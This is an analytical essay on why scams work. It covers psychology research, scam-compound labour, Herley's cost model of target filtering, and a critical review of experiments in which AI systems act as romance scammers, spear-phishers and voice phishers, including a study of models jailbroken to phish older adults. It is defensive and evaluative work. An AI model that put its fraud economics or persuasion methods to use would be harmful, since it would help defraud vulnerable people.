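Several researchers have tried to reduce scams to a short list of psychological causes. The most systematic attempt is *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British consumer regulator. They treated falling for a scam as an error of judgement, and began with 17 possible sources of error from earlier research, such as overconfidence, obedience to authority and the wish to be consistent. They then interviewed 30 people, 25 of whom had lost money, and analysed the wording of 583 scam texts. They also gave questionnaires to victims and non-victims and mailed a simulated prize draw to members of the public.

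The psychologists found two main reasons people fall for scams. Scams imitate official institutions and established businesses, which people tend to trust and obey, and they appeal to strong desires and fears, which make people less inclined to examine the details. Other causes included false urgency, small early commitments that make people feel they should continue, and huge prizes that can make the payment look trivial.

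Some victims had kept their decision from family and friends, apparently because they suspected they would be advised against it. So scammers don't always have to isolate people. Victims also reported thinking harder about the offers than non-victims did, which suggests that inattention wasn't the problem. But many non-victims throw such letters away at a glance, so they have little thinking to report.

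The scam texts show what scammers try, which may differ from what works. Scammers copy each other, so a useless phrase could appear in hundreds of letters. The psychologists acknowledge that the interviews, text analysis and questionnaires cannot establish cause and effect. Only the simulated mailing varied the message, and it could not include a request for money.

Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, studied scams with Paul Wilson, a conjuror who co-presented the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*. The presenters recreated hundreds of common scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and then gave the money back. From these scams, Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles. People don't notice a trick while something else has their attention. They obey authority, follow the crowd, want to help, and decide differently under time pressure. Their needs and desires make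 them easy to manipulate, and scammers can later use any dishonesty on the victims' part against them.

In one of the recreated scams, a woman tries to buy an expensive necklace, and two fake policemen pretend to arrest her for using counterfeit money. They take the cash and the necklace as evidence, and the jeweller thanks them. The jeweller doesn't have to believe anything implausible, because she seems to be watching a real customer, a real crime and a real arrest.

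Stajano and Wilson say that the programme was not a controlled experiment. They don't report how many people refused, and television producers have little reason to show refusals. They also say their results substantially agree with those of the Exeter psychologists and of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied salespeople's methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Exeter team took several of its candidate errors from Cialdini, so the lists are not independent. Almost any successful scam would also fit at least one of seven principles this broad.

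The psychologist Monica Whitty studied why victims stay in romance fraud. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), she interviewed 20 people, only some of whom had lost money. In her model, the criminal grooms the victim before asking for any money. She suggests that people stay partly because of near-wins. In gambling research, narrowly missing a prize encourages people to play again, and a victim who believes that a partner is about to arrive, or that one more payment will solve the problem, seems to be in a similar position.

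Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the crime into five stages, beginning with an attractive profile. She based these on posts in an online support group, interviews with victims and an interview with one officer of the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British police body. People who never replied, or who lost interest after a week, have little reason to join a support group. A model built from victims' accounts can therefore describe what happened to those who stayed, but it can't show at which stage the most people drop out.

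*What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, a review of research published from 2000 to 2021, found that most studies looked at victims and only eight looked at offenders. Five of those eight used publicly available online material, and the other three used data from West Africa. Whitty's model was the most common framework.

### How much the scammer's skill matters

Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the division's personnel department. About 260 of the staff (87%) worked on the hook and the line. Many such workers are there against their will and have no experience of fraud. They get several weeks of training, a playbook with answers to common objections, and strict quotas, which managers often enforce with violence. One survivor said workers just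 had to copy and paste scripted dialogues, though the training also covered how to give targets "emotional value".

This is roughly what we would expect if most of the result came from the design of the scam, because an organisation that needed exceptional talkers would not recruit by trafficking. Handovers also support this explanation. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematically passing victims on to other staff. Since the victim's trust survives a change of writer, it must attach to the invented person rather than to a particular operator's charm.

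Chatbots reduce the need for talent further. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators had it rewrite rough drafts in a chosen style, such as that of an upper-class professional, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies to victims. Fewer than 35% mentioned more ambitious uses, such as one operator using AI to talk to several victims at once. None reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper, but AI has since become cheaper.

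The last stage is the best evidence that these cons take skill. Insiders consistently said that organisations gave it only to their most skilled people, because it requires improvisation, close attention to the victim's mood and quick answers to resistance. A mistake at this stage could waste weeks of work. The other 13% of the division also included managers, money launderers and technical staff, so probably well under 40 people did this work.

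Their skill could still matter, even though there are few of them. Doubling the share of trusting victims who invest would bring in twice as much money, just as doubling the number who come to trust the persona would. But the organisation would want its best people at the end even if skill were equally useful at every stage, because the earlier stages have removed most of the people who would never pay, so each hour there affects far more money. The handover therefore shows that managers think skill makes some difference, but not how much. Managers would also want to take over at this point to keep captive workers from controlling the platform and the money.

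A novice's success with a good script shows that the novice's own talent matters little, but the script's author may have been very talented. Senior staff refine the scripts, and some organisations now share collections of chatbot instructions that have worked well, so one gifted author could improve the results of thousands of operators. The Office of Fair Trading report supports this possibility. It concludes that an original scam message is likely to be unusually successful, and that some people would be vulnerable to techniques scammers rarely use at present. But an organisation that starts thousands of conversations can also find good scripts by trial and error, as phishers can with lures.

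The most direct test of how much skill matters would compare how much money different operators bring in when they use the same script on similar targets. If the best made fifty times as much as the average, skill would matter a great deal. Gressel and colleagues describe job roles and quotas, but not how much each operator brings in. Maurer gives some figures, but they compare types of con rather than individual con men.

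| Type of con | Money taken |
| --- | --- |
| Three-card monte on the street, 1860s | $5 to $10 a bet, occasionally $25 |
| Card games in a simple store, before 1900 | $25 to $200 from a victim |
| Early fight, wrestling and foot-race stores | $5,000 was an excellent result |
| Big store, by 1940 | $75,000, in Maurer's example |

The amounts grew several thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom. Much of this came from changes in design, especially choosing richer victims and sending them home for money. Differences in talent between con men can't explain the whole increase, because some con men worked more than one of the cons in the table. Ben Marks, for example, dealt monte from a board hung around his neck in Cheyenne and later ran a fight store in Iowa. But the figures mix typical results with exceptional ones, and Maurer says the con men's technique also improved.

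Con men themselves thought skill was essential. Sante writes that the best of them combined high intelligence with acting ability and a gift for improvisation, and that anyone who could run a big con could run a short one, but not the reverse. According to CrimeReads' *David Maurer the Dean of Criminal Language*, Maurer told stories about pickpockets who tried to become confidence men and failed. If these stories are accurate, the big con required abilities that experienced criminals often lacked.

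We should be cautious about both kinds of testimony. A con man talking to an admiring professor has good reason to describe his work as an art, while a trafficking survivor, who may fear prosecution and feel guilty about the victims, has reason to describe it as copying out a script. The accounts may therefore differ partly because the speakers wanted people to think different things. Nobody can now check most of Maurer's evidence, because he destroyed nearly all his interview transcripts in the last months of his life. He also changed some names and attributed a few episodes to the wrong people to protect his sources.

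Each account may also be right about its own scams. A roper had to find one rich man, meet him in person and keep him convinced for days, and losing him was expensive, whereas a compound can lose nearly everyone it contacts and still make money. Skill would then matter most when the scammer can't easily replace the target.

### Expert and powerful victims

Experience and success don't reliably protect people from scams. The Office of Fair Trading report found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as lotteries or investments, and that some had successful careers. The report suggests that knowledge makes people overconfident, though greater exposure to scams could also be part of the reason. Maurer's con men claimed that more intelligent victims were quicker to see how they could profit from the deal.

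Maurer wrote that victims would empty their bank accounts, sell property and even embezzle from their employers to raise the stake. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small bank in Elkhart, Kansas, embezzled about $47 million from the bank and wired it into a romance-baiting cryptocurrency scam. The bank failed. Hanes had also taken money from his church and an investment club. In 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

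Hanes understood money and had a professional duty to recognise fraud, but he still ruined himself and his bank. His position also made the loss much larger, because a customer who tried to wire millions to a stranger would have had to convince bank staff, while Hanes was in charge of them.

Stajano and Wilson describe a case that depended on a different weakness. The hacker Kevin Mitnick posed as a policeman and got a clerk at a law-enforcement agency to look someone up in a national crime database. He was convincing because he knew the right jargon, procedures and phone numbers. Mitnick thought the police and the military were easier to deceive than other people because they have learned to respect rank. The story comes from his own book, and like the con men, he had a reputation to keep up.

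Such cases show that a human scammer can sometimes get an expert or a powerful official to do something disastrous. They don't show how often this happens, because people hear about Hanes and not about the bankers who deleted the first message. The United States has more than 4,000 banks. If scammers had approached half of their chief executives, and only Hanes had complied, the success rate would be below 0.05%. Others may have lost their own savings and told nobody, so the true rate could be much higher. The outcome is also weak evidence of the scammers' skill. A brilliant scammer might have overcome strong resistance, or an ordinary one might have reached Hanes when he badly wanted to believe in the investment.

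## Why scammers filter their targets, and what cheap AI labour changes

An ordinary scammer who writes to enough people will eventually reach someone like Hanes. Sending the messages takes little work, but talking to everyone who replies takes much more, and most of them will never pay. Scammers therefore have to choose whom to pursue, and that choice affects the number of victims, however persuasive the scammer is.

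### Herley's model

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, asked why emails offering a share of a hidden fortune so often mention a country that many people associate with scams. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. Scammers make up the corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes in these stories, so they could easily say the money was in a Swiss bank instead.

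Herley argues that the email acts as a filter. Sending it costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The scammer loses money on people who write back, ask questions for a week and then realise it is a scam. An absurd story stops most of them from replying.

In his model, a share *d* of the population would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of these people yields a net gain of *G*, and each person he pursues who doesn't pay costs him *C*. He can't see who would pay, but he can rank people by signs that make it more likely, such as having answered a bizarre email. He then pursues everyone above a cut-off, which catches a fraction *t* of the payers and a fraction *f* of the non-payers. His expected profit per person in the population is

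profit = *d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

Lowering the cut-off raises both *t* and *f*. Because the scammer starts with the best prospects, each further step brings in fewer payers for every non-payer. A small step that raises *t* by Δ*t* and *f* by Δ*f* adds *d* × *G* × Δ*t* to his income and (1 − *d*) × *C* × Δ*f* to his costs. He should keep widening the net as long as the extra income is larger, and stop when

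Δ*t* ÷ Δ*f* = ((1 − *d*) ÷ *d*) × (*C* ÷ *G*)

The right-hand side is a threshold. A sign is worth acting on for the scammer only if the share of payers who show it, divided by the share of non-payers who show it, reaches that threshold.

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would pay, that each payer yields $1,000, and that each failed conversation costs $20 of labour. The scammer can afford 50 failures for each success, but choosing targets at random would give him 9,999. The threshold is therefore 9,999 ÷ 50, or about 200, which means a target is worth pursuing only if he is at least 200 times as likely to pay as the average person. If a failed conversation costs only $0.20, the scammer can afford 5,000 failures for each success, and the threshold falls to about 2.

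The number of victims also depends on how well the signs separate payers from non-payers. In one of Herley's illustrations, the two groups' scores follow overlapping bell curves, and a randomly chosen payer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-payer 90% of the time. The table applies these curves to ten million people, 1,000 of whom would pay.

| Filter | Payers caught | Non-payers pursued | Profit if a failure costs $20 | Profit if a failure costs $0.20 |
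| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow (threshold 200) | 22 | 642 | $9,000 | $21,700 |
| Wide (threshold 2) | 700 | 988,000 | −$19.1 million | $502,000 |

When labour is expensive, a scammer does best by ignoring 98% of the people who would pay him, because looking for them would mean talking to nearly a million people who wouldn't. An absurd lure works best for him because only the most credulous people answer it. When labour is cheap, a plausible lure is better because it draws replies from many more people who would pay, and talking to the rest no longer costs much.

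In Herley's model, a scammer with expensive labour deliberately keeps the share of people who engage low, whereas the earlier sections treated a higher share as always better for the scammer. Low engagement with a crude scam therefore doesn't show that a better lure would have failed.

Cheap labour also makes the business less risky. In Herley's example, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. He has a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim, so he would filter even more strictly than the formula implies. At $0.20 an attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 50,000 attempts, and he is almost certain to find dozens of victims.

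### Cheaper persuasion and stronger persuasion

When the cost of a failure falls from $20 to $0.20, the number of victims in the example rises 32-fold, from 22 to 700, even though nobody has become easier to persuade. The same 1,000 people would have paid a human scammer, but the scammer could not afford to look for most of them. We can call this cheaper persuasion. Stronger persuasion would raise *d* itself, because people who would have refused any human scammer would now pay.

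| | Victims per ten million people | Share of those pursued who pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: 1 in 10,000 would pay, failures cost $20 | 22 | 3.3% |
| Cheaper persuasion: failures cost $0.20 | 700 | 0.07% |
| Stronger persuasion: 1 in 1,000 would pay, failures cost $20 | 2,280 | 4.2% |

Both changes lead to many more victims, so rising losses alone don't show which one has happened. The size of the rise doesn't reliably show this either. Making ten times as many people willing to pay produces about 100 times as many victims, because it also becomes profitable for the scammer to filter less strictly.

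The success rate is more informative. Cheaper persuasion lowers it sharply, because scammers then also pursue people who are unlikely to pay, while stronger persuasion raises it a little. If both happened at once, the success rate could fall even though the persuader had improved. The safest way to separate the two effects is to have humans and AI systems try to persuade the same kind of people and compare the results.

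Even if talking to people were free, a scammer could defraud only those who would pay. In the example, that is 1,000 people, 46 times as many as the scammer defrauded at the start.

### Do scammers really filter?

Herley inferred the filtering from the wording of the emails. He did not test this by sending absurd and plausible emails to similar people and counting the payments and hours of work that resulted. The wording has other possible explanations, such as scammers copying old texts that once worked.

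The clearest evidence of filtering comes from the romance-baiting compounds, where teams send an ordinary opening message and drop weak prospects afterwards. The mail-fraud databases probably helped with filtering too, since a record of past payments is a strong sign that someone will pay again. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) provides weaker support. Nearly half of the relationship-scam reports it analysed involved a loss of money, the highest share of any category. A high share is what we would expect if scammers carefully chose targets for scams that take a lot of work per person, but people who lost nothing may also be less likely to report a failed romance scam than a fake parcel message.

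Rental fraud doesn't fit the idea of absurd lures well. *The gift of the gab* (Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson, 2019) draws on 2,112 property adverts collected from the UK pages of Craigslist over three weeks in 2014. The researchers answered the suspicious ones and had 44 email conversations with what they believe were 21 scammers. The scammers often copied text and photographs from genuine listings and lowered the rent. They also tried to keep people interested by removing objections, for example by offering a flat for a month or for five years, furnished or unfurnished.

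Almost all the conversations (98%) contained more than one spelling or grammar mistake. Van Der Zee and colleagues compare the scammers to moderately skilled sales staff working from a script. That seems a better explanation for the mistakes than another deliberate filter, because some of the scammers' other errors can't have helped them. In a quarter of the conversations, they never made clear how to pay or how much, and one scammer used two different names in the same email.

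Herley's model can still account for these scams. People who answer an advert for a flat already want one, so *d* is fairly high among them, and pasting a prepared reply keeps *C* low. A scammer who makes £600 from a success and spends £2 worth of time on a failure can profitably answer everyone if more than 1 in 300 of them pay. But the model will fit almost any lure if we can choose *d* and *C* after seeing it, so a proper test would need scammers' actual costs.

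### Is AI labour cheaper yet?

AI has been able to produce a single phishing email cheaply for years. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated the cost of phishing 112 people, valuing the attacker's time at $100 an hour. A generic email took 15 minutes to prepare and so cost $25, or 22 cents a person. Researching each target and writing a personal message used to cost far more, but automating the research brought the cost close to that of the generic email.

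For long conversations, however, insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The researchers give no dollar figures, but a rough calculation makes the claim believable. Companies usually charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and a model has to reread the recent conversation before each reply. A model that reads 3,000 tokens before each reply and sends 50 replies a day would read 4.5 million tokens in a 30-day month. Reading them would cost $4.50 for every dollar charged per million tokens.

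Workers in the compounds handle dozens of conversations at once. At $3 per million tokens, using AI to replace a worker who handles 30 would cost about $400 a month, which is $135 a month for each dollar of the token price. A captive worker may well cost less than that, especially since the compounds overcharge workers for amenities. Some recruits pay for their own travel. Asia Times describes a former bank and call-centre worker from India who paid $500 to travel to Cambodia for a job that supposedly paid twice his salary.

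By the same calculation, a conversation that fails after 20 replies costs 6 cents for every dollar of the price. The $0.20 in the example is therefore realistic for people who drop out early, but much too low for people who talk for a month and then refuse to invest.

Criminals can rent other tools, including voice cloning, face-swapping and instant translation, from $50 a month, according to The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP*. These tools make human operators more productive, so their price doesn't show what it would cost to replace the operators. The same article cites a United Nations estimate that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Evidently, either human labour is still competitive or the organisations are slow to change.

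Scammers seem to be automating the simplest work first. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some scam centres. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that worked with the Associated Press, examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program manages conversations on 15 platforms, writes automatic replies, and tracks targets so that scammers can pass them to each other.

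### What the model leaves out

Herley divides people into those who would pay and those who wouldn't, but whether someone pays often depends on how long the scammer persists. Cheap labour lets him spend another month on someone hesitant, which may raise *d* without any increase in skill. This should still count as cheaper persuasion if a human with the same time would have done as well. The people a wider net brings in may also have less money, which would lower *G* and make the wide net less profitable than the table suggests.

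Targets can also learn. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are easy to notice and alert both defenders and rival criminals. If wider targeting made people so wary that only 1 in 100,000 would pay, the scammer with cheap labour would find 23 victims per ten million people, almost exactly as many as the scammer with expensive labour found before. A tenfold drop in the share who would pay seems unlikely, though, because most warnings and training achieved little in the trials. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025) drops the assumption of a fixed *d* and models scams like an infectious disease, which can spread, persist or die out. In its most plausible outcomes, the numbers settle at a steady level.

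Herley also assumes that the scammer has no competitors. Cheap labour makes it easier for others to enter the business, and they would all be looking for the same 1,000 people. Someone who has just lost their savings has little left for the next scammer, so each scammer's profits would fall. Total losses could still rise because there would be more scammers.

His assumption that scammers rarely face arrest is reasonable. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators. But companies can still disrupt scams. In August 2026, TechRadar reported that OpenAI had banned accounts used by scammers in Poipet, Cambodia (*OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). Bans like this raise the cost of AI labour, though scammers can switch to models they run themselves.

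Another defence is to waste scammers' time with fake victims. Herley suggested this in 2012, and AI can now play the victims. If the fakes only waste time, the defence is much weaker against scammers who use cheap AI labour. Using up the $1,000 profit from one real victim takes 50 fakes if each failure costs the scammer $20, but 5,000 if each costs $0.20.

Fake victims can do more damage by finding out where the scammer wants the money sent. Scammers often receive payments through mule accounts, which belong to people who pass the money on, sometimes without knowing that it is stolen. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated scammers who lose one of their 50 mule accounts each time a fake victim obtains its details. About 30% of the people the scammers talked to were fake victims. Cheaper labour made the scammers less selective, as Herley's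 model would predict. When the cost of each message fell to a quarter, they went from abandoning 14% of conversations to abandoning none.

When the cost of labour in the simulation fell to an eighth, average profit per conversation rose from 29 to 40 units. But the scammers also gave away their account details more often, so they used up all 50 accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758, and total profit fell by about 2%. Scammers today presumably meet far fewer fake victims than the simulated ones did, so cheap labour would help them more than it did in the simulation.

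## Experiments in which AI plays the scammer

AI can make fraud cheaper if it persuades about as well as a human scammer, even if it does no better. Several experiments have tested how well AI systems perform by having them carry out part of a scam on volunteers or employees, and some also had people attempt the same task for comparison.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders from the scam compounds and also ran an experiment that imitated the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the participants thought both were people. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation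 platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The agent relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The researchers built software around the model to make it text like a person, with short messages, occasional typos and delays of a few minutes. When a participant went quiet, the agent sent a friendly message if it judged that they would welcome more conversation.

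Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human one, based on an average of several standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed. When asked to install the app, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

These percentages correspond to about 10 people for the AI and 4 for the human. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human, and the difference could be anything from almost zero to about 50 percentage points. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps, which they don't report. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and p =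 0.18 if none of them did.

The human partner also suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. In the hospital phishing study, changing the pretext alone changed the click rate by a factor of up to 17, so a difference in the apps' appeal could explain much of this result. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have removed the problem.

The human partners were beginners, university employees with six hours of training who took part as one of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motivation, so they might do better than 18%. But an operator in a compound is also handling dozens of other conversations and may be less attentive than these partners were.

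The ten people who dropped out could also change the results. Gressel and colleagues say the dropouts' reasons were unrelated to the study, but they also mention lack of time or interest. People who lose interest in chatting are the kind a scammer fails to persuade. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

Despite these problems, Ashraf (2026) cites the result in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The experiment included no real operators, and nobody lost anything by installing the app. The study is better described as a promising pilot. A larger trial could settle the matter fairly cheaply. With a separate group for each partner, about 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the reported one, or about 150 if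 the true difference is half as large.

#### Why people preferred the AI

The most likely reason is that the AI was more attentive and more available. One participant called it a very good listener that was interested in everything he said, and another found its company "almost addictive". Participants also put much more into their relationship with the AI, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages, according to Gressel and colleagues. They also describe this as nearly twice as many messages as the human received, but a 70% to 80% share would be between 2.3 and 4 times as many.

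We can't tell how much of this was cause and how much was effect, since people write more to someone they already like. But if attention is the main reason, the AI's advantage is closer to cheaper persuasion than to stronger persuasion. A person with nothing else to do could also reply within minutes, remember every detail and check in after a silence. Scam organisations rarely let a worker spend that much time on one victim, but an AI can give every victim that much attention. Limiting the AI to the same number of messages and the same reply times as the human partner would show whether it had any other advantage.

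Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to choose between two partners than to notice that a single partner is artificial, as a romance-baiting victim would have to do.

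Friendliness also gives automated filters little to detect. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on simulated scam conversations. The filter that did best on other scams flagged 98% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons.

### Personalised phishing emails

Researchers have compared AI and human scammers more often by email, where a test takes minutes instead of a week. These tests usually involve spear phishing, in which the message is written for a particular person. In an early trial in 2023 with 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails written by people trained in psychological manipulation.

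A year later, AI-written phishing emails worked as well as those written by human experts. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was first reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, telling them the study was about targeted marketing emails. Their tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and then composed an email.

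| Type of email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by people | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so this is weak evidence that the AI and the experts were equally good. The true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI in one respect, because it wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one email about a research collaboration for their whole group.

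A formatting error makes the experts' result harder to interpret. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 8 of those 11 recipients (72%) clicked. Of the 13 people who got the other emails, 5 (38%) clicked. Without the error, the AI's emails might have had a higher click rate than the experts', but a difference based on so few people could easily be due to chance.

The AI had a much clearer advantage in cost. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for about four cents.

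#### A trial on 7,741 university staff

The largest comparison gave the opposite result. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. A senior phishing researcher wrote the human personalised emails, spending five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email. The researcher had the same information as the AI and used the same fake senders.

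| Type of email | Delivered | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised, written by a human | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, because it divides by the number sent instead of the number delivered.)

The human's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. This is some of the best evidence so far that a persuader's skill matters, since the recipients, the available information and the senders were all comparable. With only 99 emails, the human's true rate could be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate. One expert wrote all the human emails, so we don't know how much skilled people differ from each other.

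The AI was also far from the best available. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, to imitate a criminal who avoids commercial services. In an informal trial of theirs, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap, and might have closed it.

A fairer comparison suggests that personalising the AI's emails raised the click rate by about 70%, rather than almost tripling it as Czybik and colleagues conclude. They sent personalised emails only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, and the two groups differ. Among the roughly 600 people with online information who got a generic email, about 6% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who got a personalised one.

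More information about a person did not help the AI. People with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of its personalised emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI's emails matched long profiles less closely than shorter ones. People with a large online presence may also get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

Other studies suggest that personal details help a scam only if they are the right ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated 35 emails that AI had written using public social media posts, and found the more personal emails less suspicious. But *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about AI-written workplace emails, points out that a wrong or unusual detail can also expose a scam. An AI with access to someone's inbox would make fewer such mistakes than one that had only read their staff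 page.

Software can sometimes catch emails that fool people. In the trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how suspicious emails were, and it flagged all 51 AI-written emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails.

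### Nine emails to older adults

If persuasive power rises with general intelligence, stronger models should write more effective scam emails. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent emails written by five companies' models to 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each person received one to three emails, about 270 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link.

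| Model | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's model | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. Meta's model did best, although it was generally weaker than OpenAI's GPT, which got no clicks. This doesn't show that weaker models are better at fraud, because the difference could be due to chance. If GPT's emails were exactly as effective as Meta's, they would still get no clicks in 33 attempts about 5% of the time, and we would expect some odd results when comparing five models.

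According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the study tested only nine emails, five of which drew clicks. All eight clicks for Meta's model came from two emails. One email that fooled people offered free coffee at a charity event, which is a good lure whoever writes it. Ranking the models would require many emails from each, preferably with the same pretexts.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% doesn't show whether AI did better or worse than an ordinary scammer would have. Clicking on a link also doesn't mean that someone will lose money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

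### AI on the telephone

A phone scammer has to answer within a second or two, which used to require a person. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is phishing by voice), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that held live phone conversations using GPT-4 and a synthetic voice. They hired 240 people online to play employees of an invented company, and the system called them to try to get them to reveal the company's secrets.

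Just over half of them (52%) did. The figure was 77% among people who had no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had the strongest warning. The warning had a much larger effect than the mailings and phishing training had in real life, probably because it was fresh. This also suggests that many people could resist this persuader once they were told what to expect. The system had instructions not to insist too much, so a pushier caller might have been more successful.

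The 77% figure is hard to apply to real fraud because the secrets were made up, and someone playing a helpful employee has no reason to protect them. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to the real world. Their experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show how AI compares with them.

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, did make that comparison, but with recordings instead of live calls. Each of 4,100 American adults heard or read one call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" to the scam calls. Counting "unsure" as compliance makes the scams look more successful than they probably were.

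The story made a large difference. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for a donation request as for a call about a MasterCard account, and more than five times as high for a call in a cloned voice from a sister in distress. 36% said they would or might comply with the sister's call, which implies rates of roughly 10% for the MasterCard call and 24% for the donation call. The MasterCard and donation calls used the same five AI voices, so the difference between them must come mostly from the story.

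When a human voice made the donation request, 32.6% said they would or might comply. So the average AI voice was probably somewhat less effective than a human at this scam, though the best AI voices did about as well as humans in many of the comparisons.

People were not very good at telling AI callers from human ones. They identified AI voices correctly about 70% of the time, but they recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. Evidently they suspected most callers of being AI, AI and human callers alike. People who often used AI systems did no better than those who never used them.

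How persuasive people found the caller was the best predictor of whether they would comply. This is less informative than it sounds, because someone who has decided to comply will naturally say the caller was persuasive. The researchers conclude that the main risk from today's AI phone scams comes from their low cost rather than from "superhuman" persuasion, although they don't rule out such persuasion in future systems. They estimate that a scammer paying American wages would lose $27 an hour on such calls, while calls using the three most profitable AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour.

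A recording can't show how a caller deals with questions or resistance, and participants presumably had to imagine that the voice belonged to their own sister. *It Really Worked!* came closer to a real attack by cloning the voices of relatives and friends and calling from numbers the recipient trusted. But it involved only seven pairs of people, too few to estimate a success rate.

### Small requests and large payments

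Four of these experiments measured what people did in response to both human and AI persuaders. The last column of the table shows the odds of compliance with the AI divided by the odds of compliance with the human.

| Experiment | Request | Human | AI | Odds with AI relative to human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email trial, 2023 | Click a link | up to 79% | up to 44% | 0.2 |
| Email trial, 2024 | Click a link | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
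| Seven-day conversation | Install an app | 18% | 46% | 3.8 |
| University staff | Click a link | 24% | 10% | 0.4 |

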